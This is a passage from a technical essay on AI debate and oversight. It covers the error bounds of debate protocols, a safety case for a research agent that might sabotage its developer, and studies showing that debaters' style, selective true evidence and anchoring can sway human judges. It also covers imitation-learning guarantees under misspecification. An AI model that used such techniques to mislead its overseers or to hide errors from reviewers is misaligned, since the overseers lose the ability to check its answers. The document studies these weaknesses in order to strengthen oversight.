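Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's new power. Wei Dai's analogy replaced the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can replace every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove the result without the oracle. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob chooses the rule after seeing the question, which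 he does in the protocol as Irving wrote it. Irving's reply didn't address the analogy. The single genuine authorisation in the archive fails for the same reason as the oracle example, because Bob can replace every relevant answer. The protocol is therefore best suited to questions on which many separate judgements support the answer.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the whole approach needed a richer theory of human error. The single number ε doesn't reflect that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth, or that someone manipulating them can produce errors in a chosen direction.

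### The debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Three of the authors, including Irving, work at the UK AI Security Institute, as does the fourth, who is also at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The case rests on four claims:

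1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim involves the human oracle. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, again called M, that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide each branch. They must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. Showing that M's answers are mostly true requires limits on the systematic error of the human judges relative to reality and of the simulated judges relative to the humans. Simulating the judges adds another realizability assumption, that the AI model standing in for them can represent how they decide.

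Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to show that human error is limited. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues list the question of how much systematic error is acceptable as an unsolved problem. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, and suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to get wrong.

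The sketch uses ε for the fraction of the agent's outputs that are wrong, whereas Irving uses it for the fraction of the human's answers that are wrong. A small value of one doesn't guarantee a small value of the other. In the archive, errors in 0.1% of the supervisor's answers were enough to make the final answer wrong.

The case also requires the agent's finished research papers to pass several separate debates. If a flawed paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all five of five debates once in 100,000 times. But if it passes because the judges share a blind spot, it will pass all five.

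### Treating the human as a checker who makes mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead have a single AI system defend a claim while a person checks parts of it. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what the person thinks. For example, the claim might be that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and in each check the person compares a few randomly chosen entries with the records.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and c the lowest probability that they do it correctly. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

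q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person accepts the claim after enough passes in a row to bring the product of the q̄ values down to a chosen limit, δ, and rejects it after any failure. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI does. Suppose that each check, done correctly, exposes a false claim 10% of the time, that δ is 5%, and that the AI always answers adequately when the claim is true:

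| Chance of doing a check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

A modest rate of human error therefore only slightly weakens the protection against false claims, but it can remove almost all assurance that true claims will be accepted.

The proof works only if c holds for every question and every reply the AI might give, so an average error rate isn't enough. If the organiser always misreads session times that run past noon, and the AI can bring up such a session, c is zero for that check and passing it provides no evidence. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used a second AI system as the checker, so they don't measure c for a person.

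### Accurate reports that slant the judge's view

The oracle in doubly-efficient debate answers each question independently of the rest of the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that real judges would do the same. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose accurate evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but has also learned something that the debater selected for another purpose.

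They analyse this in the protocol with random answers, where Alice can shift every reported probability slightly in one direction. If K is 1, a shift of just under 1/2,400 hardly affects her chance of winning. But the transcript's information about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, up to a limit. Ignoring constants, the information reaches that limit after about 5.8 million steps with a shift of this size.

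Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. With K at 1 and a run of 10,000 steps, this would expose a constant shift of 1/15,000, but the verifier would have to do more work. The challenge wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention. Their mathematics also measures only what the transcript reveals, so how far it would change a person's later judgements is an open question.

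### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

Most proofs about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and make realizability explicit. The judge follows a rule from a known class, and the debaters have to work out which rule from the verdicts. The true answers are again defined as those the judge's rule supports, so the judge is competent by definition.

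If every verdict follows the rule, cooperating debaters can limit their mistakes to a number d that depends on the class. Lechner and colleagues let k verdicts depart from the rule. For some classes, every learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes in expectation for any class with a finite d.

Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees a label after each prediction, is much less affected by wrong labels. With k wrong labels, the learner makes about k mistakes plus a smaller term. For example, suppose d is 10 and 100 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong. Ignoring constants, an ordinary learner makes about 140 mistakes, while debaters may make about 1,000. The debaters do worse because they see only whether a particular set of arguments persuaded the judge, never the true answer, and one wrong verdict can mislead them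 about many later questions.

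## Checking the assumption against how people decide

The judge in Lechner and colleagues' debates follows a rule from a known class and departs from it a limited number of times. Whether any rule in the class fits a real overseer is an empirical question. Psychologists and economists have studied how consistent and predictable people are for decades, mostly using small gambles, and AI researchers now study the people who rate AI outputs. The results challenge different assumptions. A person who sometimes answers at random can still be in the model class, but a person whose answers change with what the AI tells them may not have the kind of fixed policy the proof describes.

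### Asking the same person twice

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, paid 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. Ten pairs came up three times each, with other questions in between, and the students didn't know about the repetition. Ninety percent of them changed their answer on at least one pair. Between 39% and 51% did so on each of the four pairs where neither lottery was clearly better, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six.

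This counts against a class of deterministic policies, like the one in Plaut and colleagues' proofs, but not against a class of random ones.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers asked seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students they were doing so, but 71% still gave different answers to the same question. Most of these students said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge, so their second answer depended on their first. A policy that takes the whole history into account can represent this, but doubly-efficient debate needs many independent answers to the same question, and people who hedge don't provide them.

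Raters of AI outputs also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

Even an exact agreement rate would not be enough to identify the raters' policy. Agreement would be 68% if raters picked their favourite 80% of the time on every question (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). It would also be 68% if they always gave the same answer to 36% of the questions and tossed a coin on the rest. Asking each question ten times would separate these two policies, because 11% of the questions would get ten identical answers under the first and 36% under the second. The researchers then used only the comparisons in which a rater had called one answer "much better", because the slight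 preferences were too inconsistent. That fits the lottery results, where people were inconsistent mainly on the hard questions.

### Asking different people

Companies and courts have many decision-makers, and a proof about "the human" may have to cover all of them. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the *noise audit*, in which professionals independently judge the same cases. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes an audit in which 48 insurance underwriters set premiums for realistic cases. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average premium, so if their average was $10,000, one would charge $7,250 and the other $12,750. The company's executives had expected about 10%. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives a median difference of 43% for claims adjusters. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* summarises a study of criminal sentencing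 in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

These audits matter when a system learns from a team's pooled decisions, though they don't show that any one underwriter is inconsistent. A designer can treat the team as a single random policy, "draw a supervisor, then do what that supervisor would do", but this policy changes whenever the roster does. Giving each person a severity score doesn't fix the problem either. According to Econlib's account of their book, the three authors think most noise comes from how particular judges respond to particular cases, and less from some judges being harsher than others overall.

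Among people who rate AI outputs, agreement depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it:

| Study | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) | Pairs of AI-generated research ideas | Same verdict 44% of the time, opposite verdicts 10% |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) | How similar two AI responses are | Agreement of 0.33 on meaning and 0.61 on form, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance |
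| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) | 300 AI responses, nine raters | Average correlation of 0.967 between raters |
| *LLMAdBench* (2026) | Where to place adverts in AI answers | Reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of the data |

In the first study, most disagreements involved one person calling a tie. In the second, raters disagreed with each other, but each rater's judgments were very stable when they saw a pair again in reverse order. The last figure is about averages, which can be reproducible even if individuals vary a lot.

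A pooled policy can fit the data perfectly without describing any individual. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreements among experts rating mental health AI to different clinical philosophies. Suppose half the experts always want the system to give advice and half always want it to listen. A model that recommends advice in 50% of cases and listening in the rest matches the pooled ratings exactly, but every expert would reject half of its recommendations.

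Inconsistent raters can also shift the average. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two datasets of human ratings used in AI alignment. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random error around everyone else's views, removing them should have made much less difference. They may have erred in a consistent direction or held different views. Either way, a designer can't treat their inconsistency as noise that more data will average out.

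### Patterns that rule out simple models

A class can contain random policies and still be too narrow. In the Boltzmann-rational model, for example, people choose the worse option less often as the gap in value between the options grows. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs offered either 17 tokens for certain or an even chance of 17 or 18. The second option is never worse, but on average it is worth only half a token more, or 2.5 cents. Only 6% of students were inconsistent on this pair, compared with 39% on a hard pair whose average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens. If value means average payoff, the model predicts more inconsistency on the easy pair. Even after Agranov and Ortoleva estimated the students' attitudes to risk, differences in value didn't account for the gap between hard and easy questions. A single noise level, β, therefore doesn't describe these students.

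Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that each option has a fixed value at all. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tested five gambles, A to E, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each gamble had a 1/24 higher chance of winning than the one before it and a prize 25 cents smaller. Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of inconsistency in a preliminary session and had them compare each of the ten pairs 20 times. Several tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better chance when they were far apart. They therefore preferred A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E and E to A, a circle that no fixed values for the five gambles can produce.

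Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data in 2011, along with data from more than 20 other studies. They argued that circular patterns in majority choices don't prove that anyone ever held circular preferences. Suppose someone's ranking of three options is A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B a third of the time. None of these rankings is circular, yet this person picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter and his colleagues found that many of the datasets are consistent with people having non-circular rankings that change between choices.

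The reanalysis makes people look more rational, but it doesn't support a model with fixed values, which can't produce a circle of majorities however noisy the choices are. A class of models with shifting rankings can produce one, but that class is much larger, since five options have 120 possible rankings and ten have 3.6 million.

People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% of 152 people chose it. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", only 22% of 155 people did. A class of policies that depend only on outcomes can't contain one that fits both results. This is a practical problem if the AI writes its own requests, because "delete 400 of these 600 files" and "keep 200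 of these 600 files" may get different answers from the same supervisor.

Speaking order can have a similar effect. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A judge model that takes the whole transcript as input can represent this effect, but an oracle whose answer depends only on who is accused cannot.

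### How much of a choice anyone can predict

If a model predicts people badly, it may be because they are random or because the model has missed a pattern. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure in 2022 that separates the two:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The naive error comes from a crude guess, such as always predicting the average. The lowest possible error comes from the best predictor that uses the same information about each question, and it is above zero if people's choices are partly random. A model with 100% completeness predicts those choices as accurately as this information allows.

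Fudenberg and colleagues tested *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people give too much weight to small chances and feel losses more strongly than gains. Its completeness, the share of predictable variation it captured, was about 95% for the amount of money that people considered as good as a lottery. In an earlier paper, three of the same researchers found that existing theories captured only about 15% of the predictable variation in how people make up sequences of coin flips. A model that predicts one kind of human behaviour well may therefore predict another badly.

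Larger datasets have improved predictions. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published people's choices on about 13,000 gambling problems. They found that neural networks trained on these data predicted choices better than established theories did, and that the best models let the way people weigh a gamble depend on the other options. However, the models predicted the proportion of people choosing each option, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show that they could represent any one person.

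Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues went further in 2025 with Centaur, a language model that predicts individual choices. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people whose data it hadn't seen, Centaur gave the choice they actually made an average probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with about 57% for existing psychological models. It also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training data.

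Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues criticised the claim that Centaur models human thinking. In a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven digits, Centaur recalled as many as 256. This doesn't undermine its accuracy on tasks like those it learned from. But the failure matters for a safety proof because a model that had predicted people well gave an inhuman answer outside the usual range of situations.

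### Good averages and rare cases

The file supervisor from earlier shows how little an average can tell us. Suppose only one file in a thousand now has no backup. The supervisor still approves 95% of deletions with a backup and 5% of those without, and the agent's model predicts 95% for everything. Using squared error, and a naive guess of 50%, we get:

| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
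| Naive guess | 0.2500 |
| Agent's model | 0.0483 |
| Best possible | 0.0475 |

The model's completeness is 99.6%, but its predictions are off by 90 percentage points on the only files that can't be restored. Even a score this high therefore doesn't show that the supervisor is in the model class.

Testing the model on new decisions may not help either. If one file in 1,000 has no backup, a random sample of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of including no such files. If it includes one or two, they barely affect the average accuracy. Predicting well on average is evidence that the model is close to the person in common situations. It supports a guarantee only if the harm from a wrong prediction is limited and situations in deployment resemble those in the test.

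Training can break the second condition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 95. If training removes 90% of the kind the reviewer catches and none of the kind the reviewer misses, 14.5 errors remain, and the reviewer catches only about 66% of them even though the reviewer's policy hasn't changed.

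### When the AI changes the answers

So far, the person's policy has stayed the same while the questions changed, but in practice the person may change too. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that this can happen just because dangerous cases become rare. They had people look for a tool in cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

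If the same rates applied to an overseer, the overseer would become less reliable as the AI behaved better. When 50 of every 100 requests are dangerous, the overseer would miss 7% of the dangerous ones and let through 3.5. When one in 100 is dangerous, the overseer would miss 30% and let through 0.3 per 100 requests, which is safer but more than four times the 0.07 expected at a 7% miss rate. The UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda raises the same concern about people who audit AI systems and see almost nothing wrong. Cohen and colleagues' fairness condition forbids this kind of change in the miss rate.

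Fatigue is a plausible cause of drift but harder to establish. A 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues covered 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session and recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers, who do worse anyway, tended to come last, so the decline may be due more to the order of the cases than to changes in the judges.

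The evidence is even weaker for people who rate AI outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction at once. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal this. The paper proposes a way to test the hypothesis but doesn't show that the effect occurs.

The evidence is better on how people respond to an AI's answers. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw an AI system's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This held even in a group that earned a $15 bonus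 for each correct answer. They ended up right 73–74% of the time, while always accepting the AI's answer would have scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The study doesn't fully isolate that cause, because only ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answer. They were right 73% of the time, so seeing the answer had no clear effect on average accuracy. Some of the confidence may have come from misreading difficult sources. Still, an assessor can't assume that more time and better sources will correct an overseer who starts from the AI's conclusion.

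Liu and colleagues tested more deliberate influence by rewriting one side of each debate to use irrelevant jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early point that anchored the judge. The changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single technique. Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often (48% compared with 63%), but only 30% of judges identified it.

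The effect in practice could be smaller or larger than the study found. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, which probably made the effect larger. But the debaters had not been trained to win, and training might find stronger techniques. Even a much smaller effect would be too large for the main theorem on doubly-efficient debate, which in its simplest case lets debaters mispredict the human by at most 1/1,200, about a hundredth of the study's 8.6-point effect. Debaters could in principle predict the effect of each style of argument, but the theorem gives the human one probability per question, regardless of style.

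Debate can make human judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known topics in science and technology, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 50% after a conversation with a single AI adviser assigned to defend either the true or the false answer. When judges voted in small groups after a debate, accuracy reached 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

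Carro and colleagues show that debate can improve a judge's answers, and Liu and colleagues show that style can still sway judges. For a proof, the judge's final accuracy matters as well as the improvement. Irving's protocol requires a judge who is wrong about only a small fraction ε of questions. An error rate of 42% is far higher than that, although these topics were deliberately unfamiliar.

### Tests an assessor can run

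An assessor can test the people who will actually do the overseeing, using the kind of cases they will see. Five comparisons cover most of the problems above:

| What to do | What to compare | What a difference damages |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat questions days apart, mixed with other work | A person's answers to the same question | Deterministic policies |
| Change the order or wording | Answers to versions that mean the same thing | Policies and oracles that ignore presentation |
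| Leave one unusual kind of case out of the training data | The model's predictions and the person's answers on that kind | Membership in the class |
| Give the same cases early and late | Answers in the two sessions | A fixed policy |
| Show the AI's answer or argument to only some people | Answers with and without it | A policy that doesn't depend on the AI |

For repeated questions, the assessor should report results question by question, since very different policies can produce the same overall agreement rate of 68%. The assessor should repeat hard questions the most. Repeating some of them several times in a row, as Agranov and Ortoleva did, also shows whether people hedge, which would violate an assumption that answers are independent.

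The tests of order and wording need random assignment and enough people. If answers split about evenly, a test needs roughly 80 judgements in each order for an 80% chance of detecting a 22-point effect like the one in Liu and colleagues' debates. Detecting a 5-point effect would require about 1,600 in each order. An effect of 1/1,200 would require 5.6 million, so no realistic experiment could confirm that a judge is as stable as the debate theorem requires.

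For unusual cases, the assessor should remove a whole category from the training data. If the agent has never seen the supervisor handle a file without a backup, its predictions for such files show whether the class generalises as the supervisor does. A random split would leave some of these files in the training data and make the test too easy. The assessor also needs enough test cases from that category alone. If the supervisor handles 300 of them without a mistake, the error rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Planting these cases is much quicker than waiting for them, but the baggage-style searches suggest that planting too many makes the supervisor more alert. The planted cases should therefore be about as rare as the real ones. If one request in a thousand is such a case, the supervisor has to work through about 300,000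 requests to see 300 of them.

Comparing early and late sessions works only if the order of cases is random. Otherwise the result has the same flaw as the parole study. The assessor should compare decisions across weeks as well as hours, because people learn the job. The assessor should also repeat the comparison after each major update to the AI, because a new version may ask different questions and argue for its answers differently.

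All five tests can miss an error that never varies. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can be consistent. To find such differences, the assessor has to ask people what they think the question means. The assessor also needs cases where the right answer is known from another source, in order to find a false belief that every overseer shares.

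## Calculating the loss when no policy in the class matches the human

If tests like these show that the overseer isn't in the model class, guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply. A designer can instead use an agnostic guarantee, which ensures only that the learned policy's error is close to that of the best policy in the class. This requires more data, and when a system takes many actions in a row, one mistake can lead to others.

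### Learning without the assumption

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie named agnostic learning in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). They chose "agnostic", whose root means "not known", because the designer gives up the belief that what the system is learning has a simple explanation. They built on a 1992 paper by David Haussler about how much data such learning needs, and asked how much computation it needs.

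In their definition, the learner has to achieve the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

error of the learner's rule ≤ error of the best rule in the touchstone class + ε

The *touchstone class* is the set of rules that the learner's performance is compared against, and the learner may pick its own rule from a larger set. The true relationship between inputs and labels can be anything, but the examples must still be independent draws from one distribution, a condition that fails if the supervisor tires or hedges.

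Suppose the class has 1,000 yes-or-no rules and we want ε to be 0.01 with 95% confidence. If one of the rules is true, the learner can pick any rule that fits all m examples, since at least one does. A rule with an error above ε fits all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most |Π|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's formula:

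m = ln(|Π|/δ)/ε = ln(20,000)/0.01 ≈ 990

Without realizability, perhaps no rule fits every example, so the learner picks the one with the fewest mistakes. This works if every rule's measured error is within ε/2 of its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, a single rule violates this with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up over the class and setting the total equal to δ gives

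m = 2 ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε² = 2 ln(40,000)/0.0001 ≈ 212,000

The chosen rule made no more mistakes on the examples than the best rule did. Each rule's error rate on the examples is within ε/2 of its true error rate, so the chosen rule's true error rate exceeds the best rule's by at most ε.

The learner needs so many more examples because a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. It may have to distinguish a rule that is wrong 23% of the time from one that is wrong 24% of the time, and with 990 examples, each rule's measured error rate is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points. The figure of 212,000 covers the worst case, and far fewer examples are enough if the best rule is almost never wrong.

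Those examples also guarantee less. For the file supervisor introduced at the start, the best context-blind rule is wrong 23% of the time, so 212,000 logged decisions guarantee only an error of at most 24%. Of those 23 points, 5 come from the supervisor's own randomness, which no predictor can remove, and 18 come from ignoring backups. The guarantee treats both as noise, and *Agnostic Learning*, a tutorial on the field, points out that the noise can even be adversarial.

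Kearns and colleagues gave evidence that agnostic learning is also computationally hard, even for simple lists of conditions such as "approve if the file has a backup, is over a year old and isn't in use". If the supervisor always follows such a list, the learner can start with every possible condition and delete each one that an approved request violates. But if the supervisor approves even one request that violates a condition on the list, this method deletes that condition.

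### When mistakes change what the learner sees

These calculations assume that the system will face the same kinds of cases as in its data, but an imitator's own actions can lead it into different ones. For example, a human driver stays in the lane, so the demonstrations contain few examples of a car drifting onto the verge. If the imitator drifts slightly, it reaches a situation it has learned little about and is likely to make another mistake.

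Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can compound. Suppose a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's chance of departing from the human's action, averaged over the states that the human visits. Then

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the human + T²ε

There are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

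If an imitator errs on 0.1% of the steps in a 100-step drive and each error spoils only one step, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1. If the car never gets back on the road after an error, the expected number is 4.9, and the bound is 10. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the expected number to 18.8 and the bound to 40.

This bound holds for any fixed human policy, inside or outside the class. If the class can't represent the human's policy, ε can't fall below the error of the best policy in the class, however many demonstrations there are.

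### Asking the human about the learner's own states

A designer can reduce compounding by collecting data where the imitator actually goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The human does the task, and the system trains a policy to copy the demonstrations.
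2. The system runs that policy, and the human states what they would have done in each state it reaches.
3. The system adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the policy that does best in a final test.

After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the human + uTε_N + a constant

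Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any policy in the class achieves on the states visited during training. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. For a 100-step drive, leaving out the constant, the bounds on extra cost are:

| Method | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.1% on the human's states | 10 |
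| DAgger, human recovers quickly (u = 5) | 0.1% on the learner's states | 0.5 |
| DAgger, human can't recover (u = 100) | 0.1% on the learner's states | 10 |
| DAgger, human recovers quickly (u = 5) | 5% on the learner's states | 25 |

The last row matters most under misspecification. A policy class may contain a policy that imitates ordinary driving very well but none that handles a skidding car well. Its best-in-class error is small on the states the human visits and large on those the learner visits, so querying the human may not improve the bound.

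DAgger doesn't assume realizability, but it requires more of the person than demonstrations do. They have to say what they would do in situations they would normally have avoided, and be good at recovering from the policy's mistakes. If the file agent deletes the only copy of a database, no supervisor can recover it, and u is large. DAgger also has to run flawed policies to find out where they lead, so it needs the restarts that Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

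It can also take a lot of the human's time. With one run per round, the guarantee for finite data needs a number of rounds proportional to u²T² ln(1/δ). If u is 5, T is 100 and δ is 5%, that is about 750,000 runs, ignoring constants, and the human has to label every step.

### How realizability prevents compounding

If the human is in the class, errors need not compound, even without queries. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved this for *behaviour cloning*, which here means choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. Suppose the human is deterministic and in the class, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. With n demonstrated runs and probability at least 1 − δ,

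regret ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. With 1,000 policies, 95% confidence and R = 1, about 8,500 demonstrations bring regret down to 0.01, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. Until the imitator first departs from the human, both visit the same states, so its chance of ever departing is the same on its own runs as on the human's. For a class of deterministic policies, we can reuse the first calculation above with runs as the examples. About 990 demonstrations are then enough to find a policy that departs from the human in at most 1% of runs, however long the runs are. This depends on the class containing a policy that never departs.

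The length of a run can still matter indirectly. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R equals the number of steps. If the policy follows a separate rule at each step, ln|Π| also grows with the number of steps. When the human acts randomly, regret can fall as slowly as 1/√n even if the class contains the human's policy, so reaching a regret of 0.01 could take about 99,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

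Foster and colleagues gave the imitator in their experiments the same kind of neural network as the expert, so realizability held by design. Regret did not grow with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task about closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

They also show what happens when the assumption fails. For a deterministic expert, if the best policy in the class departs from the expert on a fraction ε_apx of steps, a simpler form of cloning that counts mistakes has regret of order

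RT × (ln(|Π|/δ)/n + ε_apx)

and no better bound holds in general. With 100 steps worth up to 1 each and an ε_apx of 0.1%, the second part is 10, the same as Ross and Bagnell's bound, and more data doesn't reduce it. The factor T disappears if some candidate is close to the human by a stricter measure, the *χ² divergence* between whole runs. But that measure is infinite if the human ever does something the candidate considers impossible.

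### What an efficient learner can achieve

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how much of this loss a better algorithm could avoid. They compare the probabilities that two policies give to whole runs, using the squared *Hellinger distance*:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))², summing over all possible runs

It is 0 if the distributions agree and 2 if they never overlap. The aim is a guarantee of the form

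D²(learner, human) ≤ C × D²(best in class, human) + a term that vanishes with more data

If run quality ranges from 0 to 1, the learner's average quality falls short of the human's by at most D. Suppose the best policy in the class has a D² of 0.0001. With unlimited data, the shortfall is at most 0.01 if C is 1 and 0.1 if C is 100.

Behaviour cloning can have a large C because it heavily penalises candidates that are very wrong on rare occasions. Suppose a run is a day on which the file supervisor handles 100 requests. On ordinary days, the supervisor deletes each file with probability 50%. On one day in 1,000, a lawsuit is pending and the supervisor keeps everything. The class has two candidates:

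| Candidate | Ordinary days | Lawsuit days | D² from the supervisor | Average KL divergence per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletes 50% | Deletes 99% | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| B | Deletes 54% | Deletes nothing | 0.154 | 0.32 |

With enough data, behaviour cloning picks B because B has the lower KL divergence, even though B's squared Hellinger distance is 77 times as large as A's.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C can in principle be a constant, however long the run is. Their method compares every candidate with every other and caps the influence of any single run. In the example it would choose A, because a lawsuit day could count no more than any other day. But the search is impractical for large classes.

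Ordinary behaviour cloning has a C of order H ln(W)/δ, where H is the number of steps and W is the largest ratio between the human's probability for an action and a candidate's. A modified version removes the dependence on δ but not on H. The researchers show that no method that learns by adding up a separate loss for each step can remove the dependence on H, even with unlimited data, and this includes some interactive methods. Their proof uses a best-in-class error of only 2^(−H), so it doesn't settle whether the same limit applies when that error is larger.

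Other kinds of algorithm face a computational limit. For a simple class in which a weighted sum of known features sets the odds of each action, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can make C constant or nearly constant if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Their result does not rule out a factor such as √H. When there are only two actions, they can reduce C to about H/K by learning the sequence in blocks of K steps, but the number of demonstrations needed rises extremely fast as K grows. With blocks of ten steps, a 100-step run and an error of 0.01, their formula gives about 10⁷⁴ demonstrations if its unspecified constants are 1.

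*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* has a guarantee for a learner that knows how the environment responds to every action:

regret ≤ 3/(1 − γ) × distance to the closest policy + a term that vanishes with more data

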